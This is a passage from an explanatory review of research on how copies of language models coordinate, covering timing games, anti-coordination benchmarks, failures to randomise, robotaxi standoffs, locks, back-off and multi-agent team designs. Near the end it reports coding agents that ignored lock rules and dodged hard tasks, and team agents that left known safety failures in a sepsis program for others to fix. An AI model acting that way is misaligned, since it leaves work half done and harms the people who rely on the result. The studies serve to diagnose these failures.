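These percentages come from very few programs. Hayler and colleagues ran each pair 100 times, but most programs do much the same thing in every run, and each same-model figure comes from only three pairs. The small sample may explain why Claude's bridge programs failed 62% of the time in self-play and never in same-model pairs. With the advice on coordination, the average failure rate of mixed pairs fell from 17% to 11% in the tunnel and from 18% to 12% on the bridge, but these differences could be due to chance.

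### A war of attrition between copies

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2025, in a war of attrition between two players that share the same weights and can exchange messages. In each period, both players choose to continue or surrender. Waiting lowers both players' payoffs equally, and a player that continues when the other surrenders wins a prize worth 5. If both surrender in the same period, neither gets the prize. This also happens if both hold out until period 30, when they have to surrender.

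The first period of waiting costs 2, and each later period costs half as much as the one before. After t periods, the total is

cost of waiting = 4(1 − 0.5^t).

A player can never lose more than 4 by waiting, so one that outlasts its rival always comes out at least 1 ahead. Most of the loss comes early. After three periods a player has lost 3.5, and waiting until the end would add less than 0.5.

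These payoffs encourage long standoffs. In the symmetric equilibrium, if players can surrender before paying anything, each surrenders with probability 2/7 at the first opportunity, 1/6 at the second and 1/11 at the third. The probability then keeps falling towards zero. Both players would still be waiting at period 30 in about 24% of games. In a war of attrition with a steady cost of 2 per period, almost no games would last that long.

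Before fine-tuning (further training on this task), Gemma 3 often ended games early, but a notable share ended with both players surrendering, especially in the last periods. Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned the model by rewarding correct answers about the game, using the original model's assessments of the players, and training the pair towards an equilibrium in which neither relies on an empty threat. Mutual surrenders then fell to zero, and more games ended with one player giving way. The trend was similar in a version where the penalty for waiting changed at random, but games lasted longer.

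The fall to zero shows that copies can learn to take different roles, and the names A and B gave them a simple way to do so. It is weaker evidence about whether untrained copies choose to wait. When a player's answer contained an error, the program recorded "continue". Huh and Mohapatra acknowledge that this increased the number of mutual surrenders in the final period. Errors were most common when they added an untrained module for reading numbers. Since the training also penalised badly formatted answers, some of the improvement may have come from better formatting rather than better strategy.

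This setting also differs from the coding example because a player that has already waited a few periods has little more to lose by continuing. In the coding example, copies waiting to publish an interface lose the same amount in every period, so their total loss keeps growing.

### The timing games that remain untested

No published experiment appears to have put copies of a language model into either of Hamilton and Slutsky's games. Experiments with models have studied only related questions. Theorists are still extending the war of attrition. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), for example, studies players who gain from each moment of waiting and lose that income by moving first.

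*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had two language models repeatedly choose how much to produce in the same market over many periods. Prices rose gradually and settled above the level theory predicts for simultaneous play. The models could not choose whether to go first or second.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents can choose when to move, because each decides in every round whether to attack or do nothing. The study records when a war starts and whether one agent attacked or both did, which a timing experiment needs to measure. But the payoffs are the reverse of those in the coding example. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing, so an agent that waits risks losing the better role.

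Poor offers can also delay agreement between models, even when neither is waiting for the other to move first. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller with private information took more rounds to agree than in equilibrium, partly because sellers who went first often proposed a quantity that did not distinguish between types of buyer. That left the sorting to later rounds. The rules fixed who made the first offer, so the delay did not come from each side waiting for the other to open.

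A direct test could reuse the markets from the experiments with people, keeping the wording the same and changing only the payoffs. In theory, if announcements are binding, two copies choosing quantities will both move early, while two copies choosing prices will usually both wait if they randomise independently. If a model's copies waited equally often in both markets, their waiting would look like a habit, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 at the dining table. If they waited only when choosing prices, it would look like a response to the second-mover advantage.

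## Experiments with language model copies that had to take different roles

Two copies can move in sequence only if one acts while the other waits, which itself requires them to choose differently. The experiments in this section measured how often copies managed to choose differently and what helped them, though few offered an option to wait.

### Copies asked to give different answers

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some tried to match an unseen partner's answer, and some tried to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two people, or two separate sessions of one model, gave the same answer.

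| Task | People | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The copies generally understood what they had to do. When they tried to differ, they mostly wrote in their reasoning about choosing something obscure, but two copies often settled on the same obscure answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, the lowest rate, and copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time, the highest. Pairs of different models matched only 9% of the time on average, so much of the difficulty came from being paired with a copy.

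Ballestero and colleagues also had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, which suggests that the models could have done better in the original task. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum made no significant difference.

These questions had many possible answers, so copies could more easily give different ones than when they choose only between publishing and waiting. With two options, two copies choosing independently match at least half the time.

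### Payoff tables and player numbers

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having two copies of each model play games together. The copies played each game once, without communicating, and each knew that the other ran the same model. Each copy saw the payoff table and stated the probability with which it would choose each action. The researchers then calculated the expected joint payoff from the two answers.

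They converted this joint payoff, a, into a score. Let N be the joint payoff in the symmetric equilibrium (the worst one, if there are several), O the best joint payoff in the table and W the worst. Then

score = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower.

A score of 0 therefore matches the equilibrium, +1 is the best possible result, and −1 is the worst. Suppose a game has two actions and gives each player 1 point if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, they choose differently half the time. A score of −0.5 means they do so 25% of the time, and a score of 0.86 means 93%.

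The two models that ran on their developers' servers did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint payoff in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four kinds, including anti-coordination, where the players gain by choosing different actions. The other 11 were small open-weight models. Three of them, all from Google's Gemma family, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination but above zero when they had to choose the same action. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

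Chicken, the two-driver game, is closer to the problem of two copies that each want to follow. GPT-5.6 Luna again scored at least 0.86, while most of the open-weight models scored close to zero. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76 in chicken despite being one of the three worst performers in anti-coordination, so skill at one game does not guarantee skill at the other.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to symmetry, saying that the copies reasoned alike and had no player number to break the tie. But they also write that the program queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", and they do not print the prompt. In the two-action example above, copies that receive identical prompts and answer independently cannot average more than 0, whatever probabilities they choose. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies scored far higher, so they probably used either a player number or their different positions in the payoff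 table to tell themselves apart.

If the weaker models had the same information, they failed to use a difference available to them. In that case, the study is better evidence about whether models can use a label than about how they manage without one.

The researchers also tested the open-weight models in teams of two or three. In one game, one agent's high effort can benefit everyone, so the team wastes effort if several agents work hard and loses the benefit if none does. When agents had two actions to choose from in this game, 10 of the 11 models scored below the equilibrium and the other equalled it.

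### A label and a rule for using it

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the labels directly. In their test, DivvyBench, two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to take all eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps for an episode to succeed. In each step, both copies picked a target at the same time without exchanging messages. In the splitting version, a copy took a target only if the other had not picked it too, while in the matching version, they took a target only if both picked it.

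At temperature zero, copies with identical prompts never completed a splitting episode. They went for the same ball, collided, and then changed their choices in the same way. They also completed no episodes when one copy was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". The names distinguished the copies but did not assign balls to them.

Random choices could have solved the problem without any labels. Yuan and colleagues calculate that unlabelled copies can finish in the minimum of four steps at most 27% of the time. The last two balls are the hardest to divide, because the copies then face the same even odds as when they choose between publishing and waiting. But the copies had ten steps, and they would have finished within that limit about 98% of the time if each had picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls. Unlabelled copies actually completed only 11% of splitting episodes at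 temperature 1, even with the instructions described next. Sampling sometimes made their choices differ, but far less often than uniform random picks would have.

The instructions, called Theory of Scene, make each copy write down a few things before it acts:

- whether the scene and the roles already divide the work or leave the copies competing for the same targets
- whether each target needs both copies at once, only one of them, or a series of steps in order
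- which part of the resulting division belongs to its own role

For example, both copies might put the balls in the same order. If each ball needs both copies, they both take the first ball. If each ball needs only one copy, the Leader could take the first and the Follower the second. Both copies have to arrive at the same order, but neither has to predict what the other is thinking.

The table shows the success rates in the splitting version when the copies followed these instructions. Each figure comes from 150 episodes in three settings.

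| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

So neither the labels nor the instructions worked alone. The choice of names also mattered. At temperature zero, copies named A0 and A1 wasted 24% of their steps, while copies named Leader and Follower wasted 9%, although either pair of names distinguishes two copies equally well. The name "Leader" may make it more obvious which copy should take the first item on a list.

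At temperature 0.7, Theory of Scene succeeded in 99.6% of episodes on average across splitting, matching and mixed tasks. The best alternative, which asked each copy to predict its partner, succeeded in 71.1%. The advantage also held on three other open-weight models. On the splitting tasks, an ordinary prompt that asked the copies to reason before acting succeeded in 41% to 93% of episodes, depending on the model, while Theory of Scene succeeded in at least 98% on all four models.

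The 99.6% figure depends partly on the spare steps, though. On the first step of a splitting episode, the two copies' choices overlapped by 22%, so they could have collided up to 22% of the time. Copies taking balls can recover from a collision in the next step, but copies that publish clashing interfaces may not be able to, so the first-step result matters more for them.

Differences in what the copies see can also lead them to choose differently. When Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the list of targets in reverse order, success with the ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 95% in the splitting version. But it fell from 97% to zero in the matching version, because each copy tended to pick the first target on its own list. Two copies building software need different roles but the same data format, so a difference in context may help them divide the roles but also lead them to choose different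 formats.

### Predicting a copy and knowing that it is one

Copies that were asked to predict their partner's choice had the same problem as ContrarianBot, whose predictions about its own copy can never be correct. They were right only about 30% of the time in the splitting version, but over 90% of the time in the matching version, where acting on a prediction does not make it false.

In the splitting version, seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve the copies' predictions, but copies that made predictions still completed 73% of the episodes, compared with 41% for copies with the ordinary prompt. Wrong predictions can still lead two copies to choose differently if their mistakes happen to differ.

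Hayler and colleagues used prompts that told a model outright that its partner was a copy, in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, but they have not agreed on what it means. She can instead pay 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

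With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice. When it was also told that both players were identical instances of one model, it did so only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall over 95% of the time when they saw a dog under the standard prompt, but only about half the time with the added statement. The models also became more willing to guess when they played Bob.

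The copies acted as if they shared a natural interpretation of the light, but usually they did not. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which consistently took a lit bulb to mean a cat and so could coordinate with itself even without being told about its partner. Knowing that the partner was identical made the other models more confident but did not give them a shared convention. Copies waiting to publish could make the same mistake if each assumed that it was obvious who should go first.

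More reasoning does not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

Ballestero and colleagues found a milder effect of the same information. When models had to differ, telling them that their partner was an exact copy rather than another language model reduced agreement by a statistically insignificant 2 percentage points on average. However, models without a separate reasoning stage improved significantly, and models mentioned randomising more often in their reasoning. The two results are compatible because the information encouraged copies in Cat and Dog to rely on a convention that did not exist, whereas in the naming task it helped them recognise that their partner's first idea was probably the same as theirs.

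### Copies that remember earlier rounds

Copies on a channel usually have more than one chance, so they may learn from a failed attempt. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 copies in a ring. In every round, each copy chose one of two colours and tried to differ from both its neighbours. Because each ring had an odd number of copies, the best possible result was one matching pair of neighbours. If all the copies start with the same colour and switch at once, they can keep switching together forever.

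Each copy saw its own and its neighbours' past colours, had an ID number, and kept private notes from round to round. The table shows the share of avoidable conflicts that the copies removed, averaged over 15 rounds and five runs. A score of 100% would mean a single conflict from start to finish.

| Players | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of o3 | 73% | 58% | 70% |
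| Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Random choice | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Simple program that updates with probability 0.3 | 75% | 80% | 83% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, escaped the loops that trapped GPT-4.1 Nano. But it did only slightly better than random choice in the two smaller rings, and the simple program beat it in all three rings. Its main strength was that its copies rarely made things worse once they had found a good arrangement.

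The notes help explain how o3's copies escaped the loop. After several failed rounds, some copies wrote that a copy in conflict should wait one turn to see whether its neighbours resolved the conflict. If every copy had adopted this rule in the same round, they would all have waited and then all switched. In one ring of five, three copies held their colours while the other two kept changing, which broke the loop. Waiting worked because only some copies waited, and their notes could differ because they came from separate random samples.

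GPT-5.1 found a more dependable rule. One of its copies wrote that when everyone kept choosing the same colour, the copy with the smallest ID should switch and the others should stay. DivvyBench supplied this kind of labelled rule in its instructions. Parsaee and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 only briefly, on rings of three. They also gave o3's finished notes to o3-mini, which had always failed on its own but escaped in two of three trials with the notes. A weaker model may be able to follow a rule for taking different roles that it would not have invented.

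### Drawing at a stated probability

Copies without distinguishing labels have to rely on chance to take different roles, but models do not always randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that weaker models behaved almost deterministically regardless of the prompt, while stronger ones randomised more when told in the prompt that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

Carrying out a random draw is harder. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate request for each answer. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" 45% of the time, it did so in 2 of 100 requests. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from nearly always answering "0" to nearly always answering "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. Setting Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

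This error is a particular problem for copies that should publish with a low probability. Under the best common policy, each copy publishes with probability 0.18, but a model that always gives the more likely answer would never publish. Two such copies would therefore deadlock, even though the policy prevents deadlock when followed correctly.

Copies that see their own earlier choices could end up making the same choice at the same time. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, the models used the second to compensate for the first. When the requested probability was 0.49, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". If two copies treated publishing in the same way, both would wait in the first period and publish in the second.

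In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models to choose between two letters with a specified probability, testing nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. No model did this reliably without a tool, and showing models their past choices did not solve the problem.

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies, varying the order in which the prompt listed the two actions. When both actions were equally attractive to the player who wanted to match, the three commercial models each chose the first one listed in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster had put each action first equally often, so averaged over all the prompts, the models appeared to choose each action half the time. But two copies with the same prompt would have made the same choice nearly every time.

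The training that turns a model into an assistant may contribute to this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that after this training, models behaved less randomly and were easier for a predictable opponent to exploit in games that call for unpredictable play.

A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 greatly improved results in Foster's letter task. It helped less in matching pennies, where the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. An opponent who knew their habits could still exploit most of them. A random number generator is therefore more useful to copies if their instructions also state the probability of moving.

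## Standoffs and their remedies in deployed systems

In July 2024 the AI researcher Jakob Foerster posted a video of two Waymo robotaxis that had met at a narrow passage. Hayler and colleagues, who include Foerster, write that each car hesitated and tried to let the other through. The video inspired their Narrow Tunnel task, which copies of two language models nearly always solved when they chose their moves turn by turn.

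### A cautious rule that meets itself

Suppose a car follows the rule "if another car is waiting at the passage, stay put until it moves". A human driver who sees the car stop will usually go within a few seconds, so the rule avoids crashes and causes only a short delay. But it relies on the other driver to end the wait, so if both cars follow it, neither ever moves. Hayler and colleagues make the same point about the Waymos, whose caution works well with human drivers who take the initiative.

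Road tests will rarely reveal standoffs between robotaxis from the same fleet while robotaxis are scarce. If 1% of a city's cars belong to one fleet and cars meet at random, about 1 in 10,000 meetings is between two cars from that fleet. If the fleet's share rises to 10%, the figure is about 1 in 100.

Making every car more assertive does not solve the problem. Waymos used to let the other car go first when both reached a stop sign together, but they have become more assertive, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). If each car waits five seconds, creeps forward, and stops when it sees the other moving, two cars that arrive together will both creep forward, stop, and start counting again. A difference in their timing helps only if it is longer than the time a car needs to notice the other's movement.

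Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, a post on an airport transfer firm's blog, describes two Waymos that met head-on in a street with room for one and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. The person who posted the clip called it "10 minutes of amusement", so the standoff may have lasted about that long.

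### Later standoffs between driverless cars

Other clips that people have called standoffs often had a different cause. On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo explains in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that two had touched at low speed while turning round. The third came from the other direction and apparently stopped when it sensed them, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). A Waymo employee then came to the scene. The first two cars were probably stuck because of the contact, so the incident is poor evidence of mutual yielding.

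A clip from November 2024 looks more like the narrow passage. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two Waymos stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. If there was room for only one line of cars, one side had to go first. Underscore SF's *A New Very San Francisco Phrase Just Dropped*, which seems to describe the same clip, blames the van for stopping all four.

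Cars from different companies can get stuck too. In October 2026 a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocked one another on a street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the standoff in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), citing the person who filmed it. The Waymo kept creeping forward while the Cybercab tried to back out of its way, and after several moves back and forth the cars were still stuck. They ran different programs, so symmetry does not explain the standoff. The report instead attributes it to the companies' cars having no way to negotiate with one another, whereas human drivers would use eye contact or gestures.

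About a week later, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while another Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts by the Cybercab's passenger. The Cybercab was boxed in, so it could not have given way even if it had been programmed to. Neither Austin report gives the length of the standoff or explains how it ended.

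### Missing counts and uncertain causes

The public knows about these cases because somebody filmed them. Nobody can calculate a standoff rate from the clips without knowing how often two Waymos meet on a narrow street and pass without trouble. A standoff that ends after ten seconds is also unlikely to appear online.

There are figures for how many Waymos stalled during a power outage, but no similar counts for cars that wait for each other. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

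The causes are also uncertain. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. The cars could have had a fault, lost contact with the company or been waiting for something, and an onlooker couldn't tell which. Even in the July 2024 case, the evidence that each car was yielding is a video of how they moved, and confirming it would require Waymo's own records.

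### Fixed orders and locks

Identical programs can take different roles only if something distinguishes them or they make separate random draws, so engineers often supply one or the other. One way to distinguish them is a fixed rule for who goes first. California's vehicle code, for example, requires the driver going downhill to give way when a sloping road is too narrow for two cars to pass. Two cars with the same map can both work out which one is going downhill. On flat ground they would need another rule, such as letting the northbound car go first.

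A lock is a record that only one program can hold at a time, and it gives identical copies different roles. If two copies request it at the same moment, the computer still processes one request first, so one copy gets the lock and the other has to wait.

A lock prevents two players from acting at the same time when both would otherwise act. If each does better by waiting for the other, neither will request a lock that gives it the right to act. In the coding example, the lock should therefore protect the follower's role. The first copy to claim it may wait, and the other must publish. Both copies then have a reason to claim the lock immediately. If each is equally likely to get it, each has an expected payoff of about 3.5.

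Locks also fail if their holders do not release them. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that twenty agents at Cursor spent most of their time waiting for a lock. Some agents forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Others tried to acquire a lock they already held, or edited the shared file without one. Lin reports that more prompting did not help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished its work, but they rarely used it, so they probably did not prefer to go second.

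Cursor next let every agent write without a lock, but rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Whichever agent wrote first succeeded, and the others had to try again. This reduced the delay but did not end the confusion. The agents also avoided large, difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so none took responsibility for the hardest work.

### Random back-off

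Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one cable. If two transmitted at the same time, they garbled each other's messages. Both then stopped, waited for a random number of short time slots, and tried again. After each further collision, they doubled the range of possible waits, up to a limit.

| Retry | Possible waits, in slots | Chance of another collision | Chance that all retries so far have failed |
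|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 0 to 15 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |

Two computers need about 1.6 retries on average. Doubling the range keeps the first waits short when only two computers compete and spreads out the attempts when many do.

Computers can resend a garbled message, but a clash between published interfaces may be final, so copies should draw a random delay before their first attempt. Suppose each copy in the coding example draws a delay of 0 to 7 periods, then publishes unless the other already has. They clash in one game in eight and wait 2.2 periods on average. Each copy's expected payoff is 2.97, slightly less than the 3.05 from the best common policy.

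Cars meeting at a narrow passage are more like computers sharing a cable. If both creep forward at once, they can stop and each draw a new random waiting time, as long as they are moving slowly enough to stop safely.

### Timeouts

A timeout changes the terminal rule by requiring a player to do something else after waiting for a set time. That action matters as much as the time limit. If two copies each wait ten minutes and then publish, the timeout turns a deadlock into a clash. A timeout works better if it adds a random delay, names one copy as the leader, or passes the decision to somebody else, as when a robotaxi company sends an employee.

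Engineers put timeouts on locks so that a lock becomes free again if its holder crashes. But if the holder is only slow, two agents may both work as though they had the lock.

Some systems end a run without checking whether the agents are stuck. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of Claude agents with a program called magelab. It wakes an idle agent when a task or message arrives, and it ends the run when no agent has anything left to process or when time runs out. If two agents each ended their turn to wait for a message from the other, magelab would end the run just as it does when the work is finished, so the deadlock could be mistaken for a completed task. The paper does not report any such case.

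### Coordinators and SyncPlan

A coordinator removes the choice of timing by telling each agent when to act. In *SyncPlan*, one language model writes a list of actions for each agent in a single call. The lists can make an agent wait until another agent reaches a certain point in its own list, or until something in the environment changes, such as an enemy coming into view. A separate program carries out the lists and pauses only the agents that have to wait.

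The program checks for deadlock at every frame of the game. Another component requests a new plan when changes in the game make the old one obsolete. The coordinator also learns to avoid deadlocks, because its training penalises plans that cause them.

In the standard version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the trained system completed 96.1% of tasks in about 5 seconds of running time. The best competing system based on a language model completed 91.3% and took 38 minutes, because it called the model repeatedly during play. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the deadlock detection contributed.

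The deadlock check covers only waits for a named agent. If A and B each wait for a file that the other has yet to write, both are waiting for changes in the environment, so the check finds no loop of agents waiting for one another. The system would then have to rely on its other check or on the time limit. Two copies that choose not to publish would be even harder to detect, because neither has recorded that it is waiting.

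A coordinator can cause delays of its own. At Cursor, Lin found that hundreds of agents had to queue for a single "integrator" that checked and merged their work, so the company removed it. In another design, one agent had to plan, launch other agents, review their code and merge it. It sometimes slept at random or stopped launching agents. Cursor eventually used planners that divided the project among themselves and gave tasks to workers. The workers did not communicate with each other, and each edited its own copy of the code. The system ran for a week without intervention and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. It tolerated some conflicting edits, because preventing every conflict would have slowed it down.

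### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Work can also stall because no agent realises that it should act. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen when one agent has a tool that another needs and neither thinks to coordinate. They illustrate such risks with invented examples, but Srinivasan and colleagues measured a related problem.

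Researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

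In the sepsis task, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent when the model was Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, but only 1 point below when it was Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. The table shows each arrangement's improvement over the basic team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
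|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Neither the lead's effect in the news task nor the group chat's effect in the sepsis task was statistically significant.

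Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, found fewer of its failures, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but explained much less in the news task. This is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between arrangements, because the researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them at random.

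The researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not reliably close the gap in the sepsis task, but making only one coder responsible often did. The result fits the theory that copies need different roles, since the same instruction to all eight gives them no way to decide who should check.

Some of the agents' behaviour does resemble waiting for another to act. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded cases in which an agent acknowledged that a failure needed fixing but said somebody else should fix it. If every agent did this, the failure would go unfixed, as in a volunteer's dilemma in which nobody volunteers.

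But most of the problem was not a standoff over timing. The coders completed their assigned parts, and in the basic team they could not message one another to ask whether anyone had tested the whole program. The task gave no agent a larger payoff for going second. A longer deadline or a random delay would therefore do little for such a team unless some agent also had the job of checking the complete program.
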